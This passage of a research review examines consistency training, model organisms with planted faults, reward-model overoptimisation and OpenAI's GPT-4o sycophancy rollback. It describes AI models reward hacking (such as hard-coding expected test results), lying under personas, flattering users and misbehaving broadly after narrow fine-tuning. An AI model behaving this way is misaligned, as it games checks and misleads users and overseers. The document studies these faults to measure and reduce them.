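A second version of the objection is that a model which doesn't know the answer cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, argue this from experiments on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Their figures suggest that the models could distinguish the two to some extent. On questions they could not answer correctly alone, the models accepted a correct suggestion 82% and 81% of the time, but a false one only 58% and 45% of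 the time. A model may recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced. Before training, Gupta and colleagues' smaller models showed much less of this ability, following correct cues only 2 to 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

A model could also be selective without recognising the right answer, by resisting suggestions on questions it can answer and deferring on those it cannot. Across all cue positions, Gupta and colleagues compared the points of influence lost by correct cues on unknown questions with those lost by wrong cues on known ones. Their threshold for a selective method was a ratio of 0.5. The ratio was between 1.1 and 1.4 for seven of the eight combinations of model and method. It was 3.55 for Llama with BCT, because that training barely reduced the following of wrong cues overall.

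So if training makes a model less responsive to correct hints, that counts as rigidity only where hints are reliable enough to justify changing an answer. The experiments do not show how often hints are that reliable in ordinary use.

### Ignoring more than the hint

The objection does not cover instructions, which call for a change in behaviour whether or not they contain evidence. Tang and Khanna trained each of their two models on its own reasoning and answer from a neutral prompt, a target like BCT's. The pressure came from a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation. One such instruction was to agree with the user, and another was to play a persona with a reason to lie.

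The training achieved its aim. QwQ contradicted what it said under a neutral prompt on 0.7% of test items, down from 66.6%, and the DeepSeek model did so on 2.5%, down from 50.4%. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed. But both models also stopped using harmless parts of their prompts. Each kept only 2 of the 30 secrets it was asked to keep, down from 27 and 28. QwQ's compliance with ordinary system-prompt instructions dropped from 94.2% to 74.8%, and the DeepSeek model's from 82.4% to 54.8%. Before the training, QwQ always obeyed an instruction never to use commas, but afterwards it did so only a fifth of the time.

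This is clearly rigidity, though the evidence comes from one training run per model, and the pressure was in the system prompt itself. Tang and Khanna largely prevented this rigidity by keeping the same target answers but adding a short passage to the reasoning that acknowledged the pressure and declined to follow it. They also mixed in examples of harmless instructions. Compliance and secret-keeping stayed close to their original levels, and the false statements remained rare.

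Agreement with users who suggested the correct answer did not recover. It was 77.0% on QwQ, down from 91.5% originally, and 52.8% on the DeepSeek model, down from 88.9%. Most of the loss came on questions the models could not answer alone, where they had learned to read the suggestion and reject it. On these questions, QwQ now accepted 30% of correct suggestions and 4% of false ones, while the DeepSeek model accepted 25% and 2%.

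### The same cue in another place

Moving a suggested answer to a different part of the prompt adds no evidence, so a model that has learned to resist it should resist it anywhere. Gupta and colleagues placed the same suggestions at four points in the prompt: before the question (as in training), just before the answer options, just after them, and at the end. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions. A negative number means the model followed them more often than before.

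| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
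| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

This is brittleness. Most of the trained models ignore a right answer suggested at the start but still accept a wrong one suggested at the end. Late cues also had a stronger effect before training, but that does not explain the pattern. Among combinations of wording and position that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and only 17% when it came after them.

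RMCT on Llama is the real exception. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that every method on Llama would lose at least 30 points of its reduction when the cue moved after the options, but RMCT lost only 22.7. Gemma's apparent robustness under RMCT is mostly an artefact of how often it answered D. After training, it chose D on 54% of questions without any cue, and a model that answers D regardless will appear unaffected by cues towards A, B or C. Under a stricter count that corrects for this, the reductions at the last two positions were 18% and 10%, no better than BCT's 36% and 14%.

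The training also transferred unevenly to five other kinds of cue, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation. RMCT transferred best on both models, although Gupta and colleagues had expected BCT to do so on Gemma. BCT raised Llama's rate of following one kind of cue, a distracting argument, from 50.9% to 74.3%.

Tests on the models' activations are consistent with this partial repair. In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues had identified a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. For each wrong answer that a cue still caused after training, they reran the prompt with these heads' activations replaced by their values from the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, while the same procedure on random heads corrected at most 12%. Before training, it had corrected 82% on Gemma and 65% on Llama. These results suggest that training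 did not remove the route through these heads.

They had correctly predicted that Llama would keep using these heads, but their more specific predictions were less accurate. They expected ACT and AttCT to reduce some Gemma heads' attention to the cue by at least 30%, but the reduction was 11% to 14%. Copying parts of the trained attention weights into the original models suggested that ACT and AttCT act mainly in layers before these heads. In Llama, however, copying attention weights from the layers after these heads reproduced a quarter of BCT's corrections, and they had predicted under 15%. The copying test cannot locate RMCT's changes, because RMCT also alters other weights.

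Tang and Khanna found that such training is easy to reverse on purpose. Ten further training steps on deceptive examples raised their improved QwQ's rate of false statements from 2.9% to 59.3%. It is less clear whether harmless further training undoes the improvement. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, it made every model follow cues more, but the original models changed too. They had predicted that each method on Gemma would lose at least a quarter of its benefit, but BCT lost only 19%.

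### Teaching a model when to yield

BCT's targets ignore whether a cue is right, so Gupta and colleagues tried two versions with different targets. One shifted the targets towards the cued answer by Bayes' rule, as if cues were right 80% of the time. The other used an answer key to keep correct targets, replace wrong targets when the cue was right, and drop the remaining examples. They predicted that on Gemma each version would keep at least half of BCT's resistance to wrong cues while halving the loss of influence from correct cues. Both predictions failed. With the answer key, resistance to wrong cues fell from 30.4 points under ordinary BCT to 22.9, while the loss of influence from correct cues fell only from 38.4 points to 24.3.

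Placing the training cues at all four positions reduced the brittleness. For cues at the end of the prompt, the reduction rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma, while Llama went from a 21% increase to a 55% reduction. But this training also made Gemma ignore more of the correct cues, whose influence fell by 66.8 points.

Training on arguments has had more success. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. Each reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. A reply that kept the right answer and led to two more correct replies would score 3, while one that accepted a false answer might score 0. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same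 message. Each training set contained only cases where the model should resist persuasion, only cases where it should accept persuasion, or an equal mix.

In their test conversations, each model started with a correct answer and then saw an argument for a wrong one, or started with a wrong answer and then saw an argument for the correct one. The table shows how often two Llama 3.1 models gave the correct answer afterwards, as a percentage averaged over three runs.

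| Training | 8B, should resist | 8B, should accept | 70B, should resist | 70B, should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Both | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only to resist made both models far worse at accepting corrections. It did not help the larger model resist, because in some runs that model began refusing to answer. Mixed training made both models better at resisting and at accepting. It made a third model, Mistral-7B, much better at resisting but slightly worse at accepting. Mixed training also stopped the 70B model from losing accuracy when asked whether it was sure.

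To find out what the mixed training had taught the 8B model, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when it would switch answers. They could do so with 96% accuracy from the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the alternative. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference, and neither did whether the alternative was correct once the other factors were included. The model seems to switch when it gives the alternative a higher probability, which works as long as the answers it rates as probable tend to be correct.

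That rule is weaker against plausible falsehoods. In a separate test where an adversary argued for false claims, the untrained 70B model adopted them 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.7% after mixed training and 15.1% after resist-only training. The two trained models differed most on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. There, the rate was 27.5% after mixed training and 2.4% after resist-only training.

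It isn't clear why this worked when the corrected BCT targets did not. The debates included arguments, while Gupta and colleagues' cues gave only an answer letter, and the two teams also used different training methods. Gupta and colleagues cite a benchmark on which preference training taught models when to accept a suggestion, but direct imitation of the same targets did not. Preference training doesn't always work, though, since Ma and colleagues also used it and often failed to improve both abilities together.

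## Which existing faults consistency training strengthens

The consistency methods described so far use a model's own behaviour as the target. That works if the behaviour is sound, but a model that already has a fault would learn from faulty examples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested how consistency training affects such models. They expected it to make some faults more common and others rarer.

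### Models with a deliberate fault

Faults that arise naturally are hard to study, because researchers often don't know the right behaviour or what else might explain the wrong one. Africa and Mani therefore used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. The term comes from biology, where it means a species convenient for experiments. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues argued for using such models when there was almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as models deceiving their trainers.

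Africa and Mani made 108 models, each with a single fault, by fine-tuning seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.

| Fault | Training examples | Test | Average rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Low-stakes cheating, such as hard-coding the results that a test expects | Cheating on 24 tasks | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | Harmful replies to 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
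| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance goes with a good rating | Applying that pattern to reviews that break it | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems on greatest common divisors, where the model confirms a user's correct answer | Confirming a wrong answer | 77.6% |

Emergent misalignment is the least familiar of these faults. As the researcher Owain Evans explained to 80,000 Hours, a little extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a well-behaved model misbehave in many unrelated ways. Models trained on the sycophancy examples also generalised beyond them. They learned to confirm whatever the user proposed, although none of the examples showed a model accepting a wrong answer.

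The next step was to apply one of seven consistency methods. In five of them, the faulty model writes responses to new prompts and then trains on those responses:

- Self-Confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse-Decoding produces three responses with different procedures for choosing words, and a small ranking model picks one.
- Multi-View Consistency asks for a plain answer, an answer with reasoning and an answer in a data format. It keeps the plain answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
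- Self-Refinement has the model write a draft and then an improved version, which it keeps.
- Self-Rewarding has the model score its own response from 0 to 5, and trains it on the response with the score in front.

The other two are ACT and BCT, which use pairs of clean and cued prompts. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their results by fault add up to 682. The reported total seems to include 80 runs for ACT and BCT combined, while the detailed tables list 80 for each.

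### Choosing the highest-scored response

Some of these methods use a score to choose among several responses. Africa and Mani prove that if the probability of a fault never falls as the score rises, the highest-scoring of k independent samples is at least as likely to show the fault as a single sample, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If the probability of the fault never rises with the score, choosing the highest-scoring sample never makes the fault more likely, and neither does increasing k.

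Suppose low and high scores are equally likely, and the fault appears in 20% of low-scored responses and 40% of high-scored ones. A single sample has the fault 30% of the time. If the higher-scored of two samples is chosen, it has a low score only when both do, which happens a quarter of the time. The chosen response then has the fault ¼ × 20% + ¾ × 40% = 35% of the time. With four samples the rate is 38.75%, and it cannot exceed 40% however many are drawn.

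Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for the same effect. Let g be 1 if a response has the fault and 0 if not, and let U be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of N samples changes the fault rate by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The covariance is positive if faulty responses tend to rank higher. In the example, if we rank tied responses at random, U averages 0.25 for low-scored responses and 0.75 for high-scored ones. The covariance is 0.025, and doubling it gives 0.05, the same increase of five points.

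### Reward hacking fell and sycophancy rose

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control in which the models trained on one response per prompt. Each response was generated by always taking the most likely next word, with no scoring or selection.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
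|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Plain self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

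The paper's main text also gives −21.5 for Diverse-Decoding on reward hacking, averaged over 27 runs instead of the roughly 25 in the table. The two extra runs probably used the 70-billion-parameter models, on which reward hacking rose.

The five methods that generate training responses showed no systematic effect on spurious correlations. ACT and BCT moved them in opposite directions, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper's title in the conference listing, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, fits these mixed results better than the word "entrench" does.

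Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which a fault became less common. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlations in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. The low figure for sycophancy does not distinguish runs with no change from runs in which sycophancy rose. The significance tests also treat each run as independent, although many are repeats of the same model with a different random seed.

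The large effects of ACT and BCT need particular caution, because those models also seem to have lost much of their general ability. They scored 0.28 and 0.26 on MMLU, where guessing gives 0.25, while models trained with the other methods scored about 0.52. A badly damaged model may fail to cheat because it can no longer follow the task, or fail to correct a user because it can no longer work out the divisor. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the paper's MMLU scores for 482 runs with the other five methods average about 0.52 when grouped by method but 0.33 when grouped by model. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, the same two methods reduced MMLU accuracy little or not at all.

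### How much of this comes from consistency?

Plain self-training reduced reward hacking more than Self-Confidence, Multi-View Consistency or Self-Rewarding did. So a model's reward hacking can fall simply because it trains on its own responses, without any test of agreement. Diverse-Decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking significantly more than plain self-training did.

Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates on Llama-3.1-8B with reward hacking. Self-Confidence reduced the fault by 17.1 points with one candidate, 19.5 with four and 9.8 with sixteen. Self-Rewarding reduced it most with one candidate, by 22.0 points, and had no effect with eight. Because a single candidate leaves nothing to select between, selection cannot be the main cause of these reductions.

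The exact effect sizes are doubtful. The stated starting rate is 22.78%, but the reported fall in a related experiment with the same stated rate is 39.0 points, which is impossible because a rate can't drop below zero. Diverse-Decoding raised reward hacking by 9.8 points with two candidates and 4.9 with four, yet elsewhere in the paper the reported result for the same method and model is a fall of 61.3 points.

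Selecting responses by score also seems to matter little. Africa and Mani sorted responses into ten groups by score and measured the fault rate in each, which gives an estimate of η. In most cases, the rate varied little across the groups. For reward hacking on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, it ranged from 47% to 56%, so choosing a different score group could change the rate among the training responses by at most nine percentage points.

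They conclude that the main cause is distributional shift, meaning that the training responses as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. This explanation is plausible for Self-Refinement, which asks the model for a revised answer. It fits Self-Confidence with one candidate less well, because that candidate is an ordinary sample from the model, apart from settings that make unlikely words rarer. The shift should therefore be small by their own definition, but the reduction was nearly as large as with four candidates.

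Another experiment tested whether the source of the responses matters. Replacing half of them with responses from an 8B model without the fault increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5 points to 39.0. Replacing half with responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct decreased the reduction from 24.9 points to 2.4. The 19.5 and 24.9 figures are both for no replacements and should be identical, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of the noise.

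Africa and Mani think that scoring and selection contribute to the increase in sycophancy, because plain self-training left its average rate almost unchanged. However, the largest increases among the five methods came from Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, which, as described, do not choose among several responses. The direct comparisons with plain self-training were also weak evidence, since only Multi-View Consistency increased sycophancy significantly more. When a separate reward model chose the responses, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average increase was just 1.5 points.

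Almost all of the average increase in sycophancy came from one model, the Llama-3.1-8B base model. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Across the five response-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on this model and fell by 0.2 points on its instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani infer that instruction tuning protects against the effect. But the average increase over all five models was only 4.2 points, so the other three must have averaged less than half a point. Two of those, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, are also base models, so the lack of instruction tuning cannot be the whole reason for the increase.

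### Stable and fragile faults

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable and weakens those that are fragile. If a model shows a fault no matter how it samples or formats its response, most of its training examples will contain the fault. If the fault appears only under particular conditions, consistency training may remove it. In their view, agreeing with the user is one simple strategy that works everywhere, while reward hacking is a collection of narrow tricks.

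Researchers measured stability by giving the same prompts to Llama's 8B and 70B instruction-tuned models and computing the KL divergence between the two models' responses. The divergence was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. They also read the responses and found that sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely.

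But this measure compares two models, while the hypothesis is about what one model does when its sampling or prompt changes. It also measures differences in wording, so a model that cheated in a different way on every attempt could show high divergence even though its fault was completely stable. The tasks differed too, since the sycophancy prompts were all similar arithmetic problems and the reward-hacking prompts covered six kinds of task. Before consistency training, the two faults had almost the same average rates, 77.6% and 76.1%. A better test would measure how often each model repeats its fault across samples and rewordings, then check whether that predicts the change after training.

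The results from the 70-billion-parameter models make the explanation harder to assess. Reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacks more coherently, which would make the fault stable. This may be right, but they suggested it after seeing the result, and their stability measure cannot test it because it combines the two model sizes. The study also used only one random seed for each combination of model, fault and method.

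One other analysis gives the hypothesis modest support. The judge model rated replies to the open questions from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Consistency training reduced the share of replies scoring below 20 by 1.6 percentage points and the share below 40 by 6.7 percentage points. Africa and Mani conclude that it mostly removes borderline misbehaviour and leaves deeply entrenched misbehaviour in place. But the below-40 group includes more replies, so its share had more room to fall.

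### Models that start without the fault

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' experiments but increased it in Africa and Mani's. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. The training spreads a model's behaviour on clean prompts to other prompts. That behaviour is usually good in ordinary aligned models, but a model organism may respond badly even to clean prompts, in which case the training spreads the fault. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the original model behaved safely.

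This makes sense in general, but it does not fully explain the sycophancy result. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the cued prompt adds the user's claim that it is 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so a model whose only fault is agreeing too readily should still answer 7. Training it to give that answer to the cued prompt as well should make it less sycophantic. Perhaps fine-tuning had also affected the models' answers to direct questions, or the loss of general ability made them worse at spotting the user's mistake.

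Methods that choose among responses have little effect on a fault the model almost never shows to begin with. If p is the overall fault rate, the covariance in the earlier formula equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average U^(N−1) between faulty and sound responses. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when p is 30% but about 0.01 when p is 1%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia make a similar point about training on a learned reward, where the effect nearly disappears if the model answers confidently regardless of what the user believes.

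This is a good reason to correct sycophancy before consistency training, as Africa and Mani recommend. They also advise testing for faults again afterwards, because developers who customise a base model may apply consistency training before they have trained it to behave well.

It is still uncertain how far results from induced faults apply to faults that develop during ordinary training. Sycophancy learned from 20 arithmetic examples may differ from sycophancy learned from many thousands of human ratings. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes work at Anthropic in which models discovered reward hacks while training on coding tasks and then misbehaved on unrelated ones. Such models would be more natural candidates for a test of consistency training.

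## Optimising an imperfect reward too hard

Africa and Mani planted reward hacking in their models on purpose, but it can also develop in ordinary training because the reward is usually a proxy. Chatbot developers, for example, can't ask people to rate every reply, so they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human comparisons between pairs of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

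At first, higher scores usually mean better replies. As training continues, the policy can move towards replies that the reward model overrates, so quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it using the proxy gap, a reply's true value minus its proxy reward. Training on the proxy favours both good replies and overrated ones, whose gap is large and negative.

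### Two fitted curves

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. After using this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

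They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but the replies it keeps follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

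Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. The table applies the first formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| d | KL (nats) | Samples needed (n) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
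| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4, beyond which the chosen replies are worse than unselected ones. With the same constants, the second formula would peak at d = e³ (about 20) and reach zero at about 55.

The constants differ between methods, so those two peaks are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation pressure across methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

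Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate close to the starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

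In both studies, the "true" reward was a model's judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, such as when raters choose a reply that only looks right. The proxy and gold models may also share weaknesses, and if a policy exploited one, the gold reward would rise with the proxy and the curve would not show the problem.

### Why the gold reward falls

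Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores two points above average then has an expected quality one point above average. Expected quality rises half as fast as the score, so choosing a higher-scoring reply never lowers it.

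Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those on which the proxy reward model was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that b shrank smoothly as they made the proxy larger, since a larger proxy may be more robust to unfamiliar replies.

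A reward model's accuracy matters most on the replies that score highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives this mathematically and shows that a proxy with errors on those replies can look acceptable at a small KL, then cause win rate to collapse as KL grows. A reward model that ranks the best replies correctly can guide training well even if it misranks mediocre ones, so its average accuracy on ordinary replies poorly predicts how well it will withstand optimisation.

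Once the true reward starts to fall under best-of-n selection, selecting more strongly is unlikely to bring it back up. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so a true reward that has risen and then started to fall will not rise again.

### How much optimisation the data can support

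Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons led to better gold rewards, but they had no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

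The argument treats the true rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of m draws lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so each extra draw adds less than the one before. A KL divergence of K nats is enough to pick the best of about e^K replies, which limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The comparisons impose a separate limit, because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M replies. The lower of the two limits determines the best possible result.

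This means that how far trainers optimise, K, should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. More data also brings diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over that range. Their gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 replies and found the number of samples at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that number, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't show which logarithmic formula is better. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M when the labels contained no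 noise. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%.

The new formula describes the height of the peak but doesn't explain the fall after it. The proof that the limit is achievable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never reduces the expected true reward. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing replies rather than training a policy, and best-of-n reached a KL of only about 8 nats. This work therefore doesn't test a replacement for Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curves.

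Evidence on whether larger policies resist overoptimisation is limited. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews later findings, which are mixed, and notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five model sizes.

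Two recent studies go beyond Gao and colleagues' set-up. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models with up to 32 billion parameters that process both images and text. Reward hacking became less common with larger models and better-designed rewards, but the rate was still 11.9% in the best condition. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter policy against reward models of five sizes. The paper does not claim that the gold score improved at every step or with every increase in reward-model size.

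### What a KL penalty can prevent

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, whose strength β the trainers choose. It helps if the reward model is accurate on replies the original policy would give and becomes less reliable as the trained policy moves away from the original.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, but it didn't raise the peak gold reward or show where it was. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

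A penalty on distance from the reference policy has an advantage over an entropy bonus, another common way to restrain training. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts, which pulls it back towards the reference, while the entropy bonus provides no such pull. In experiments on Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, all the models quickly overoptimised at one learning rate, whatever the size of the entropy bonus. KL was also an unreliable warning sign, because values that accompanied severe overoptimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model caused no immediate collapse in the smaller and larger ones.

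Developers can also update the reward model with new comparisons collected during training. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds b d log k to the final gain. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds would raise the gain from 5 to about 12. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

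### When rare errors are enormous

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), with c > 0, as t grows.

Suppose a policy behaves normally except in a fraction 10/t of its replies, which the reward model overrates by more than t. These replies add at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, however large t is. The table compares the resulting KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the original probability of such an error is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

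| t | Share of replies changed | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the reward stays high, so no fixed β rules out the policy. Almost all the policy's replies are the same as before, so its true quality hardly changes. With the light tail, the same increase in reward requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

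Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality indefinitely if the error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition. Suppose the proxy is exact for very good and very bad replies but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores could then go almost entirely to mediocre replies that the proxy overrates, even though the errors have a light tail.

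They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would give an extreme score. Using the best text they found in 1% of replies would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it could have missed larger errors.

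If reward models usually have light tails, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, because text that exploits the reward model also tends to be worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Their proof shows that harmful policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. A bounded reward, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, rules out the heavy-tailed case, but a policy can still hack the reward by earning full marks without doing the task. This happened when majority-vote training led a model to give the same answer to almost every question.

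### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce this behaviour and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

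OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

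OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The company compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users, partly using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and those users seemed to like the new model. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, so this result was little independent evidence of quality. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway.

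This is good evidence that a deployed model can get high immediate ratings from users and still behave in a way its developer considers harmful. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also published no curve of quality against training, so we can't tell whether quality rose and then fell as training continued. A moderate amount of training on a badly weighted set of rewards could have had the same result.

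### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

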